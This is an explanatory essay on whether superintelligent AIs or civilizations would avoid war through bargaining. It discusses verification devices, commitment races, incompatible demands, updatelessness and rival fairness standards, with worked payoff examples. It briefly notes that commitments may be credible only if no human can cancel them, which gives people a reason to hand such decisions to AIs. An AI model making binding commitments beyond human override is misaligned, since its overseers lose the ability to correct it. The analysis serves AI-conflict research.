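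In this setting, DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the players can reach any feasible result in equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what it could expect if the others punished it without revealing their secrets. These include results that waste no resources. In their dispute, A and B could always avoid war, with a strong B getting more than a weak one. Without proof of strength, any deal that always kept the peace would have to give a weak B the same as a strong one, because a weak B would otherwise lie about its strength.

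The theorem assumes that the players start with the same probabilities about each other's private information and can prove what they reveal. It also assumes that they can make their commitments depend on each other's and that they share a source of randomness they all trust. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no present human institution or AI system has the transparency and commitment ability it requires. They present the result as an ideal standard for agents without a trusted third party.

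They also describe how AIs might do this. Each AI places a copy of itself in a secure box, where the copies can read each other's code but can't act on the outside world. The copies then report the agreed results to the originals. If a copy tries to send out anything that the other side's device withholds, the box deletes its contents. This way, A could learn that B is strong without learning where to attack it.

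DiGiovanni and Clifton also wrote a program for conditional disclosure that works by simulation, like Oesterheld's. It doesn't require identical code, but an opponent can exploit it slightly because it sometimes cooperates unconditionally. If it does so with a probability of 1%, an opponent can expect to gain at most about 2% of the game's largest payoff by cheating.

### What may be too complex to check

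These results assume that verification is possible, but some facts about a civilization may be too complicated to verify. Clifton suggests that the only way to find out how willing a civilization is to fight might be to run resource-intensive simulations of what it would do in many hypothetical situations. Even then, it could be hard to tell whether the civilization had supplied accurate information for the simulations.

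DiGiovanni and Clifton raise a similar problem about source code. An AI can show its code to a rival, but it must also prove that this code actually controls its behavior. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that revealing code may be impractical and different ways of implementing commitments may be incompatible. It isn't obvious that greater intelligence solves these problems, because superintelligences would be better inspectors than humans but would also have more complicated systems to inspect.

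The two sides might also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Fearon, following the economist John Harsanyi, holds that fully rational agents with the same information would agree on the odds of winning. If analysts disagree only because the problem is too complicated for them, he counts this as a limit on their rationality. Superintelligences would have such limits too, since no computer can work out every consequence of what it knows. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein warns that humans and human-level AIs may analyze information very differently. Two superintelligences with separate origins could have the same problem, though probably to a lesser degree.

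Partial progress can be worse than none. Suppose A can bind itself to destroy 50 of B's units unless B hands over 20, and carrying out the threat would cost A 10. If nobody can verify such commitments, everyone ignores the threat and A has no reason to make it. If everyone can verify them, and gives in when threatened, A takes 20 units from each victim but never has to destroy anything. Now suppose only half of A's potential victims can verify the commitment. Those that can will pay, and the others will refuse. A expects to gain

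0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 10 = 5

from each threat, so it goes ahead. Half the time it has to carry out the threat, which costs the two sides 60 units between them. Clifton reports that game-theoretic modeling at the Center on Long-Term Risk supports the general point that making commitments more credible can increase the losses from conflict.

### Too many peaceful deals

When verification works, it works for AIs with almost any goals. The theorems about programs and devices don't require the players to be kind, or to want what their makers intended. An unaligned AI whose goal is to count grains of sand could submit the same program as an aligned one. Whether or not a civilization's AI is aligned, wars over hidden strength, shifting power, first strikes and indivisible prizes should become rarer as verification improves. This supports a substantial part of the claim that superintelligent civilizations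 would become equally good at bargaining, whatever their values.

But the devices create many peaceful equilibria, and the players still have to settle on one. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a real estate office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and seller sign the same one. They think the two will probably manage this if they can talk first. Fearon, too, thought it farfetched that two states would miss a good outcome if coordination were their only problem. But he was discussing a game in which both sides prefer the same outcome, whereas in the bargaining range any contract that is better for A is worse for B.

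Suppose A submits a device that keeps the peace only if A gets 65 units, and B submits one that keeps the peace only if B gets 60. Each device reads the other correctly, finds that the terms are incompatible, and starts a war. This happens even though no information is hidden and both sides keep their commitments. Clifton warns that better commitment technology could make such clashes more common, because it makes committing to incompatible demands easier.

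Shared conventions might help the two sides settle on the same terms. Goldstein argues that human enemies limit their wars partly by relying on obvious similarities, such as both having cities and civilians they can agree to spare. He doubts that humans and AIs would have enough such similarities, and civilizations that evolved around different stars might have even fewer. Either side could avoid the clash by reading the other's device before choosing its own, but this doesn't work if both sides wait.

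## Why might two very capable bargainers still make incompatible demands?

Either side could prevent incompatible demands by waiting to read the other's commitment, but whoever commits first can ask for most of the 100 units, so each would rather the other waited.

### The race to commit

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes commitment races, in which each party gains by committing before it learns what the other has committed to. One of its examples is Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other does best to swerve. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

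Kokotajlo's argument is about agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. He describes them as both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats unless they fear that doing so will invite too many more. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do.

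Being first in this sense depends on what each party knows about the other when it commits, not on clock time. Two civilizations a million light-years apart could both be first, because each could bind itself long before any signal from the other arrived. A civilization could also lose the chance to be first just by thinking. If it works out from theory what a distant rival must have committed to, it has the same reason to give in as if it had received a message.

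Each party therefore has a reason to keep studying, since that makes a foolish commitment less likely, but it also gains by stopping and committing a little before the others. They would all be better off if everyone studied for longer. Kokotajlo argues that an AI may commit before it is wise enough to see this danger, even if a superintelligence would see it.

The pressure to make binding commitments could begin while humans are still in charge. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that some commitments may be credible only if no human can cancel them. This gives people a reason to hand such decisions over to AIs, which becomes more dangerous if other actors make incompatible commitments.

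*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), an online forum post, argues that an AI can take its time over a commitment as long as it doesn't look at its rival's, and that a sensible AI will use that time to choose a moderate demand and a measured punishment. Suppose both sides demand 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half a percent of the pie for every percent by which its own final share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, so a small clash wastes 6% of the pie but doesn't start a war.

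A few days later, the author reported a possibly fatal flaw. An AI with this policy might do better by adding an exception for any rival that committed to an ultimatum without knowing about the exception. Giving in to such a rival avoids a fight, and it can't have encouraged the ultimatum, since the rival didn't know the AI would give in. But if many AIs add the exception, rivals will profit by committing blindly to large demands, and the race may start again. The author still thought measured punishment could keep a small clash from growing into a disaster.

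### A gamble that both sides can take

Clashes can happen without haste, though haste makes them more likely. Suppose A and B each commit to demanding either 60 or 40 of the 100 units, without knowing the other's demand. If both demand 60, they fight, and war is worth 30 to each. If both demand 40, they split the remaining 20 equally and get 50 each. The table gives A's result first and B's second.

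| | B asks for 40 | B asks for 60 |
|---|---|---|
| A asks for 40 | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| A asks for 60 | 60, 40 | 30, 30 |

This is a game of Chicken, with asking for 40 as the equivalent of swerving. Let *q* be the probability, in A's opinion, that B will ask for 40. Then A expects

60*q* + 30(1 − *q*) = 30 + 30*q*

if it asks for 60, and

50*q* + 40(1 − *q*) = 40 + 10*q*

if it asks for 40. The first is larger whenever *q* is above 1/2. So if A thinks there is a 60% chance that B will ask for 40, it expects 48 from the high demand and 46 from the low one, and it asks for 60. If B thinks the same about A, it also asks for 60, and they go to war.

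Both will then wish they had asked for less, but neither miscalculated. Each took a gamble that was worth taking on its own estimate, and one bad result doesn't show that a 60% estimate was wrong. Because war is costly, some deal would always have been better for both sides in hindsight, but asking for little wasn't necessarily either side's best choice beforehand.

A more destructive war makes the gamble less attractive. If war is worth only 10 to each side, asking for 60 gives 10 + 50*q*, and *q* has to be above 3/4 before it beats asking for 40. In general, if war is worth *w* to each side, where *w* is less than 40, the threshold is

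*q* = (40 − *w*)/(50 − *w*).

If war is worth −100, because it would destroy much that the two sides already own, each side would have to be more than 93% sure that the other will ask for 40 before asking for more itself. This threshold approaches 100% as war gets worse but never reaches it, so two sides will still fight if each is confident enough that the other will ask for only 40.

### Before and after the programs are known

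A real commitment could be much subtler than a fixed demand for 60. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a general model in which each party commits to a bargaining program, meaning the whole procedure it will follow in the negotiation. Each program can depend on the other side's program. For example, A's program might be to demand everything if A can prove that B's program would eventually agree, and otherwise to insist on at least 50 and fight if B refuses.

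The second of the model's two phases begins when each party knows which program the other has committed to. The programs then exchange demands and declare what they will do if the talks fail, such as fight or leave the resource alone. If the demands are compatible, the parties divide the resource. If they are incompatible, as when A's program demands 50 and B's demands 70, each program does what it declared. The parties may understand each other perfectly by this point, but their programs already determine what happens.

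The most important decisions therefore come in the first phase, when a party can do three kinds of things. It can commit to a complete program or to a limit on the programs it may choose later. It can open or close a channel through which it would learn about the other side's commitments. It can also prepare by thinking longer or developing better ways to make commitments.

DiGiovanni assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither party has private information of the kind that Fearon blamed for wars. He also leaves out reputation, since only two parties interact at a time. But he doesn't assume that the parties have accurate beliefs about each other's programs before they commit, so they can still make incompatible demands.

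In this model, an intelligent party might also choose to stay ignorant. Suppose A is working on a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that it will stick to that program. If B knows that A is watching, B has a reason to commit to a high demand at once, because A may adapt its program to accommodate the demand. If A makes itself unable to see B's commitment, that commitment can't influence A's choice, and B gains nothing by rushing. But B can protect itself from pressure in the same way, and then both choose their programs without knowing what the other has chosen.

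### Three ways to avoid a clash

DiGiovanni considers three ways in which parties with these abilities might make sure that their demands fit together, and argues that each can fail.

B can try to avoid an incompatible demand by looking at A's program before choosing its own, perhaps on a server that both sides trust, and then asking for whatever A's program leaves. But A can foresee this and write a program that asks for 60 if B looked and 40 if it didn't. If B looked, it probably did so in order to adapt, so it will probably accept the smaller share.

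In the example, looking at such a program gets B 40 units. B can get at least that much by asking for 40 without looking, and it can expect more by asking for 60 if it thinks A's program is more likely than not to ask for 40. So B is back in the original game. If A's program can't detect whether B looked, A can watch the server and commit to a high demand as soon as B visits it. Looking would still prevent war, and B will prefer to look if it is worried enough about war. Otherwise B may decide not to accept peace on those terms.

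B could also choose its program blindly, but pick one that demands 60 and lowers the demand to 40 if 60 is incompatible with A's demand. If both sides use programs like this, they never fight. But if A expects B to use one, A does best with a program that demands 60 and never lowers its demand. If each side expects the other's program to back down, both submit programs that won't.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two AI assistants arrange a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one employer and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both employers get nothing. Each employer expects the other's assistant to insist on its own employer's favorite slot unless it faces a program that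 always insists on the opposite one, in which case it will give way. Such a program would be clever, because it takes advantage of flexible opponents and still gets a meeting with stubborn ones.

Each employer expects the other's program to back down, and the best reply to such a program is a stubborn one. Both therefore submit stubborn programs and the meeting never happens, even though either assistant could read the other's code and both employers would have preferred the third slot to no meeting. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this a subjective equilibrium: each program is the best choice given its owner's beliefs, but those beliefs are wrong. They also study programs that renegotiate after a clash, which give the other side less reason to be stubborn than programs that simply back down.

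The last possibility is that A and B share a decision procedure. Suppose they are exact copies in mirrored positions, and both know it. Whatever A asks for, B will ask for too, so the only possible results are 30 each and 50 each. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice will ask for 40, so both ask for 40 and there is no war.

They needn't even be exact copies. Suppose A thinks there is a probability *c* that B's choice will mirror its own, and that B will otherwise certainly ask for 40, which is the belief that most encourages A to be aggressive. Asking for 40 then gives A 50 units in either case. Asking for 60 gives it

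30*c* + 60(1 − *c*) = 60 − 30*c*,

which is less than 50 whenever *c* is above 1/3. So in this example a moderate resemblance is enough to keep the peace, as long as both sides believe in it and treat it as evidence. This is one of the better arguments for expecting superintelligences to avoid clashes.

But the AIs would have to be alike in the whole process that leads from evidence to a commitment. Two AIs could use the same decision theory and still model the dispute differently, pay attention to different evidence, or take different shortcuts in calculations too long to carry out in full. They might also make their commitments at different stages of development, before either had reached the method of reasoning they would eventually share.

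In the example, it is also obvious what counts as the same choice, because the two positions are identical. If A instead had more ships and B had more people to feed, making the same choice could mean taking equal shares, shares in proportion to strength, or shares in proportion to need. The two sides would need the same idea of fairness before they could make the same choice.

### Would rational agents learn to predict each other?

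When A and B both ask for 60 and fight, they aren't in a Nash equilibrium, since either could have got 40 by asking for less. If rational agents always ended up in equilibrium, two programs that both demand 60 wouldn't meet by mistake. Some theorems support the hope that rational agents do reach equilibrium.

The best-known result was published in 1993 by the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) presents it, the players face the same game repeatedly and see every move. Each updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and chooses the moves that are best according to those beliefs. The players' beliefs must also contain a grain of truth, which means roughly that they don't rule out what actually happens. Then, for any margin of error, the players are very likely to be within that margin of a Nash equilibrium from some point on.

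If A and B played the 60/40 game every day, with small skirmishes in place of wars, this would be reassuring. But it can be hard for both players' beliefs to contain a grain of truth. Suppose each is certain that the other either always asks for 60 or always asks for 40. After their first clash, each concludes that the other always asks for 60, so each switches to 40. Both have now done something the other considered impossible, so neither can use its beliefs to predict what the other will do next.

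This example is crude, but more flexible players can have the same kind of trouble. Nachbar later showed that learning and optimizing can conflict, as Kang (2026) recounts in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*. If players must respond perfectly in every situation that could arise, their best strategies may be ones their opponents can't learn to predict. Norman found in 2022 that players can avoid this problem if they only have to predict and respond well in situations that actually occur.

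Norman's solution excludes games in which every player would get less by moving first and letting the others respond than it could get against opponents trying to hold its payoff down. In the 60/40 game, a player gets 60 by moving first and can still get 40 against an opponent trying to hurt it, so this condition doesn't exclude A and B from the long-run argument.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) constructed a class of strategies that includes every strategy a computer program could follow, along with the best responses of players who are uncertain which strategies in the class they face. Players with suitable beliefs over this class approach a Nash equilibrium in any known repeated game. If each player instead acts on a guess drawn at random from its beliefs, they approach an equilibrium even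 when they don't know the game. Kang proved a similar result for AI agents that sample guesses about their opponents in this way instead of calculating an exact best response.

Another argument, which doesn't rely on repeated interaction, is that a rational agent could predict another rational agent by working out what it would do in the other's position. If both are excellent reasoners, their predictions should be excellent too.

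All these arguments face the difficulty that two civilizations may have to choose their programs before they have any history together. The theorems describe what happens eventually, but learning to avoid a second war doesn't help much if the first one destroys half the disputed region. A could study how B has treated others, but those dealings probably had lower stakes, and B may have changed its mind about other agents since. Two careful forecasters could also extrapolate differently from the same record, and the record might not show which of them was right.

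The result from Wyeth and colleagues also depends on the players sharing a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that themselves consult the oracle. Several consistent sets of answers may be possible, but the players all know which one their oracle gives. Two civilizations that had never communicated would have no obvious way to select the same set.

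Bargainers can predict the other side by imagining themselves in its position only if there is just one rational choice there, or if the other side thinks the way they do. In the 60/40 game, asking for 60 and asking for 40 are both rational, depending on what a bargainer expects the other to do. Rational agents might fall into several groups, with members of each group good at predicting each other but much worse at predicting outsiders. Civilizations from different stars could easily belong to different groups.

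The theorems also assume that the players use whatever they observe. In a commitment race, a party may avoid observing things, because a rival can exploit a party that adapts to what it sees. Until it has committed, each side therefore has a reason to refuse the information that would bring the two into equilibrium.

Even reaching an equilibrium wouldn't guarantee peace. In the only equilibrium of the 60/40 game that treats the two sides alike, each asks for 60 with probability 1/2, so they go to war one time in four. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) calls the problem of choosing among equilibria "unsolved and arguably unsolvable", and says it may be unsafe to assume that players reach any equilibrium.

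Defenders of convergence can reply that the two sides might start by trading messages or dividing a few asteroids, and so learn about each other before they dispute anything as large as a galaxy. This would help if they hadn't yet committed themselves on the larger questions. But each side would know that the other was learning from these small disputes, so it would have a reason to bargain harder in them than the asteroids alone would justify. The theorems are good evidence that superintelligences with a long shared history would rarely surprise each other, but much weaker evidence about strangers who made their commitments in advance.

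### Agents that don't need to rush

Perhaps a sufficiently sophisticated AI doesn't need to make early commitments. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning what it now knows. When it sees that a rival has irreversibly committed to a demand, it considers which policy would have been best from the start, given that rivals may have predicted what it would do, rather than just choosing the best response to that commitment.

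*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) gives an example in which B predicts A's policy perfectly and moves first in a game of Chicken. A loses 1 if it swerves after B drives straight on, loses 10 in a crash, and loses nothing if B swerves. If A is an ordinary agent, it will swerve when it sees B driving straight on, and B knows this, so B drives straight on. If A is updateless and its policy is to drive straight on whatever happens, B predicts this and swerves.

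Suppose there is a probability *p* that B is "crazy" and will drive straight whatever A does. If A's policy is never to swerve, it loses 10*p* on average. If A's policy is to swerve when B drives straight, it loses 1, because a normal B will then drive straight too. So A should be stubborn only if *p* is below 1/10.

An AI that commits early might never have thought of crazy opponents. If its commitment is rigid, it will crash into the first one it meets. Macé and colleagues propose an open-minded alternative. When the AI notices a possibility it had overlooked, it works out what probability it should have given that possibility at the start, and follows the policy it should have adopted then. If it now thinks *p* should have been above 1/10, it swerves.

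This answers part of the persistence claim, because an open-minded AI can outgrow commitments it would have made only because it was young and hadn't thought of something. But in a game of Chicken, a normal opponent can exploit this by driving straight, so that the AI thinks of crazy opponents and swerves. Macé and colleagues accept this drawback because the alternative is to stick to a policy that the AI itself now considers mistaken.

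Two updateless bargainers can end up back in Chicken. If A lets its demand depend on B's, B has a reason to ask for more, so A may decide to ignore B's demand. B may do the same for the same reason. Neither then changes its demand, even if it later learns exactly what the other wants. They are in effect playing the 60/40 game with the probabilities they started with. If each initially thought the other would probably ask for 40, both ask for 60.

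The decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the researcher Martín Soto debated this after Soto published *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). Yudkowsky objected that a rational agent should never need to avoid information. An updateless agent responds to news as its earlier self would have wanted, so learning can't harm it unless some perverse agent punishes it for learning, even though doing so hurts the punisher. Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn as much as they like, but he thinks they still face the problem of deciding which of their actions should depend on what they learn. Adapting to a rival's behavior avoids some clashes but invites exploitation, and how an agent should balance these risks depends on its starting beliefs. Updateless agents that start with different beliefs can therefore adopt incompatible policies.

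Soto also questions the intuition that a superintelligence must be clever enough to avoid making incompatible demands. Turning the solar system into computers is a task of fixed difficulty, so an AI that keeps improving may eventually manage it, but beating a copy of yourself at Go doesn't get easier as you improve, because the copy improves too. Similarly, smarter bargainers can find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to get a larger share. The Go comparison probably overstates how hard bargaining is, since two Go players can't both win but two bargainers can both avoid a war.

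DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict overall, because extreme demands are usually riskier than moderate ones: fewer kinds of opponents will accept them. But he disagrees that enough intelligence guarantees peace. He thinks an AI with unusual values or unusually confident beliefs might still find an extreme demand worth the risk. Kokotajlo doesn't expect disastrous commitments by default either, but he thinks the stakes justify much more work on preventing them.

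## Would a shared idea of fairness prevent the clash?

Two civilizations could make compatible demands without talking first if both had the same idea of fairness and each asked only for its fair share. When A and B are in identical positions and dispute 100 units, 50 each is the obvious answer. In most disputes the parties' positions differ. Game theorists have proposed general standards for dividing things in such cases, but two of the best-known can give different answers.

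### Two standards for the same stars

Suppose A and B dispute 100 stars. A can use all of them and values each at 1. B can use only 50 and values each of those at 2. If they fight, both get nothing, or (0, 0) with A's value listed first. The best available deals run from (0, 100), where B has every star, through (50, 100), where each has 50, to (100, 0), where A has every star.

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed choosing the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over conflict. At (50, 100) the product is 5,000, and no other deal does as well, so each side gets 50 stars. This is the only rule that meets four requirements, or axioms:

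- No other available deal is better for both sides.
- If the two sides' positions mirror each other, they gain equally.
- The units used to measure each side's satisfaction make no difference.
- Removing deals that the rule would not have chosen makes no difference either.

In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975), Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced the last axiom and got a different rule. They objected that a party can lose under Nash's rule when its options improve. For example, suppose the best deals run from (0, 100) through (75, 75) to (100, 0). Nash's rule selects (75, 75). Then a discovery improves the best deals, which now run from (0, 100) to (100, 70). Whatever A gets, B can now have at least as much as before, and usually more. But Nash's rule now selects (100, 70), so B loses 5. Their replacement axiom, monotonicity, rules this out.

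Their rule starts from the most each side could get without leaving the other worse off than in a conflict. It then picks the best deal that gives each side the same fraction of its own maximum gain. In the dispute over stars, each side's maximum is 100, so the rule selects about (66.7, 66.7).

| Standard | A's stars | B's stars | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
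| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 66.7 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

This rule has its own oddity. Suppose A cannot use more than 66.7 stars. The deal the rule selected is still available, but A's maximum has fallen, so the rule now gives A only about 57 stars. A loses almost 10 stars because some deals nobody was going to choose are now impossible. Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, explains that no rule can avoid both oddities while keeping the first three axioms.

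If A follows Kalai and Smorodinsky while B follows Nash, A asks for 66.7 of the 100 stars and B asks for 50, so they clash. Neither has made a mathematical error, and greater intelligence wouldn't obviously help them decide which axiom to give up. Nash wrote that his mirror-image axiom expresses equality of bargaining skill, and Kalai and Smorodinsky keep that axiom. So two equally skilled civilizations could each follow a standard that includes this axiom and still make incompatible demands.

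Each side may also be tempted to choose the standard that suits it. Nalebuff (2019) observes that negotiators do this, and describes one of his own negotiations, with a partner 2,000 times larger that could save the two of them $5 million on ingredients. He also cites a 1986 result by the economist Eric van Damme, in which a procedure for resolving disputes between competing standards leads to Nash's standard. Both superintelligences would know of that procedure, but A would also know that agreeing to it would leave it with 16.7 fewer stars, so it would need some reason to agree.

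### Cooperative agents with different norms

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) calls this problem normative disagreement. The parties disagree about which principle to use when choosing among deals that benefit them all. In one example, two players get nothing unless they choose the same concert. Bach is worth 4 to one player and 1 to the other, while Stravinsky is worth 2 to each. A player who wants the largest total chooses Bach, and one who cares most about whoever gets less chooses Stravinsky. A player who wants to maximize the product of the two players' average gains would toss a coin to decide.

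Stastny and colleagues trained simple AI agents with methods designed to produce cooperation, then paired agents that had trained separately. In games like the prisoner's dilemma, where there is only one obvious way to cooperate, the paired agents usually cooperated. In bargaining games where the players' positions differed, they did somewhat worse even when they had the same standard of fairness, and much worse when they had different ones. In one game, an agent mistook its partner's attempt to be fair for cheating and punished the partner.

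The researchers then built agents that accept several standards and switch when they notice that the other player is following a different one. In the concert game, these agents failed to coordinate only if they had no standard in common. But an agent that accepts two standards ends up following whichever one a stubborn partner insists on. Its flexibility prevents clashes but makes it exploitable, as was true of programs that back down. The agents were tiny compared with today's and knew exactly what their partners wanted, so the experiments don't indicate how often superintelligences would clash. They show that agents can be good at cooperating in one kind of game and bad at it in another.

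### Making unfair demands unprofitable

The two sides may not need the same standard of fairness if each can respond sensibly to a demand it considers unfair. Economists study such responses with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who considers only the current offer will accept $1, and a proposer who knows this will offer $1. A responder who refuses everything below $5 avoids being exploited, but gets nothing from a proposer who honestly believes $4.99 is fair.

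*Ultimatum Game*, an online explainer, describes Yudkowsky's solution, which is to refuse unfair demands just often enough that they don't pay. If $5 is fair and the proposer demands $6, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than

5/6 × 6 = 5,

so it would have done better to ask for $5. The responder still gets $4 most of the time. The explainer cites experiments in which people accepted $4 out of $10 79% of the time but $2 only 27% of the time, which is a harsher version of the same policy.

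The general rule follows from the same reasoning. Let *x* be what the other side demands, *f* what the responder considers the other side's fair share, and *w* what conflict is worth to the other side. If the responder accepts with probability *p*, the demand doesn't pay as long as

*px* + (1 − *p*)*w* < *f*,

which means that *p* must be below

(*f* − *w*)/(*x* − *w*).

In the dispute where war is worth 30 to each side, B should accept a demand for 60 with a probability slightly below (50 − 30)/(60 − 30) = 2/3. The worse conflict is for the side making the demand, the less often the responder has to refuse. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (Samin, 2024) applies the policy to a game of Chicken in which the fair result is worth 2, winning is worth 5 and a crash is worth −100. A driver facing someone who has committed to going straight should swerve about 97% of the time.

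This policy would remove the reward for committing first, because the responder treats a demand for 60 the same way whether the other side committed to it a minute ago or a million years ago. The responder doesn't have to commit first itself or refuse every unfair demand.

But two sides can still lose a lot by disagreeing about what is fair, even if neither is trying to exploit the other. Suppose A believes that its fair share of 10 units is 6, while B believes that A's fair share is 4. A demands 6, and B accepts with a probability slightly below 4/6, so on average they lose over a third of the 10 units. If B thought A's fair share was 5.9, it would refuse only about 2% of the time. In the dispute over stars, B follows Nash and thinks A should get 50, so it accepts A's demand for 66.7 slightly less than 75% of the time. The rest of the time, they go to war because they prefer different axioms.

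The policy also has to allow for other responders who give in too easily. If 10% of responders accept anything, and the rest accept a demand for 6 with probability 5/6, the demand brings in an average of

0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.1,

which is more than the fair 5. To make it unprofitable, the others have to accept less than about 81% of the time. If half of all responders accept anything, the others have to accept less than 2/3 of the time. A civilization therefore has to estimate how many pushovers there are in the universe before it can decide how often to refuse, and another civilization may make a different estimate.

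Repeated offers also let a proposer gain by opening with an unfair demand. Suppose a proposer demands 9 out of 10, which the responder accepts about half the time, and offers an even split if the responder refuses. The proposer then averages about 7. A discussion under Samin's essay covers two defenses. The responder could refuse every unfair offer that follows a refusal, or explain its policy first and randomize only over the other side's final offer. Either defense could make the responder miss out on a good deal if the other side had a legitimate reason to come back with better terms, such as new information about what the goods are worth.

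### Worse deals for both

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, earlier proposed a procedure that doesn't require anyone to risk a war. Each side starts with the deal it considers fair. If the other side refuses, the first side offers a series of deals that are worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side, such as (100, 100), then (98, 99), then (96, 98). The other side does the same from its own starting point, and they settle where the two series meet. If one side's idea of fairness is too extreme, the series may not meet before one side prefers conflict.

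Suppose A thinks 60–40 is fair, B thinks 40–60 is fair, and war is worth 30 to each. Starting from the split it considers fair, each side reduces the other's share by 1 unit for every 10 units it gives up. They meet at about 37.8 each. This wastes about 24 units, perhaps because they leave part of the region empty, but both do better than in a war. Under random refusal, B would accept A's demand for 60 less than a third of the time.

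A can't gain here by claiming to have a greedier standard. If A says that 65–35 is fair and B's standard stays the same, they meet at about 37.2 for A and 32.2 for B, which leaves both worse off. However much A asks for, B won't accept a deal that gives A more than the 40 units B considers fair, and each step down from B's fair deal gives A less.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who replied to Yudkowsky, suggested giving each side exactly what the other considers its fair share. In the example, both would get 40, and they would waste only 20 units. But if A then claimed that 65–35 was fair, A would still get 40 and B would drop to 35. A could therefore threaten to do this without losing anything, whereas under Yudkowsky's version A would lose a little. *Ultimatum Game* reports that Armstrong had also proved that no bargaining solution can avoid all waste while giving the parties no reason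 to lie about what they want.

The procedure works only if both sides agree to use it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that Yudkowsky did not prove that each side would want to. In DiGiovanni's example, an AI called Clippy expects its opponent, Friendly, to back down. Clippy refuses to take part because, if it agreed to step down after a clash, Friendly would have less to fear from one and might demand more.

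The 60/40 game shows how large this effect could be. When a clash meant war, which gave each side 30, asking for 60 was worthwhile only if the other side was more than 50% likely to ask for 40. If a clash gives each side 37.8 instead, the threshold falls to about 18%. Friendly could promise not to demand more because of the procedure, but Clippy would then have to verify what Friendly would have demanded without it.

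### Would only foolish agents race?

Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo's argument that commitment races happen only between agents that act like idiots when they meet someone who seems committed. A sensible agent would answer a demand for $6 with the policy of random refusal, and the other side couldn't get around this by committing earlier. Yudkowsky also compared commitment races to the prisoner's dilemma. He had doubted that two perfectly sane superintelligences who knew each other well would have to betray each other, so he looked for a better theory of rational choice, and he recommended the same doubt about commitment races. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because the two sides in a prisoner's dilemma don't have to choose among peaceful deals that they rank differently, as bargainers do.

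Kokotajlo agreed that an agent that deserves to be called rational would probably handle these situations well. But he worried that people might build the purely consequence-driven AIs that his argument was about. When asked to explain rationality, experts today usually offer a theory that describes such agents. An AI might also learn to reason this way early in its development, since it works well when no other agents are around.

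Wei Dai, who introduced updateless decision theory and had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general theory. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he was describing properties a solution should have and couldn't derive one from first principles. Nobody has shown that a single solution exists. If one does, and superintelligences can find it, the lack of a general theory is only a gap in human knowledge.

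DiGiovanni argues that random refusal fully solves the problem only if nearly every agent capable of high-stakes bargaining adopts it, with compatible ideas of fairness, or if the other side chooses the best response to it. Suppose B adopts the policy, but A has already committed to demanding 60 because it expected most civilizations to give in. B's policy makes A's commitment unprofitable, but A didn't take that policy into account when committing, so they go to war a third of the time. B might say that A should have studied its policy first, but A had the same reason to ignore B's policy as B had to ignore A's commitment.

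Kokotajlo accepted that some agents might be committed to hurting anyone who resists them, but expected AIs to handle such conflicts better than humans do. AIs can learn from human cultures' long experience with oaths, threats and rules of fairness. An AI could also put off thinking about what its rivals might demand until it has found a good way to bargain. A civilization that expects to meet many agents that can resist exploitation has a strong reason to ask for less. If some civilizations expect to meet pushovers instead, Yudkowsky's policy limits what they can gain but doesn't prevent every war.

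### Is symmetry a natural meeting point?

Even without a theorem, very different minds might settle on the same standard because it stands out. Game theorists call this a focal point, an option each party chooses because it expects the other to. It is also called a Schelling point, after Thomas Schelling, the economist who developed the idea, and Yudkowsky hopes that fairness could be a "Galactic Schelling Point". Under his procedure, a party gains nothing by claiming more than others think it deserves, and one that settles for less encourages others to exploit it.

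Symmetry makes a good focal point because an alien can recognize it without knowing anything about human culture. Stastny and colleagues point out that when the players' positions are symmetric, every impartial standard recommends the same result, if necessary by tossing a fair coin. Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule both divide 100 units equally between identical parties. DiGiovanni adds that evolution tends to favor a preference for symmetric deals. The appeal of symmetry is a good reason to expect extreme demands to be rare.

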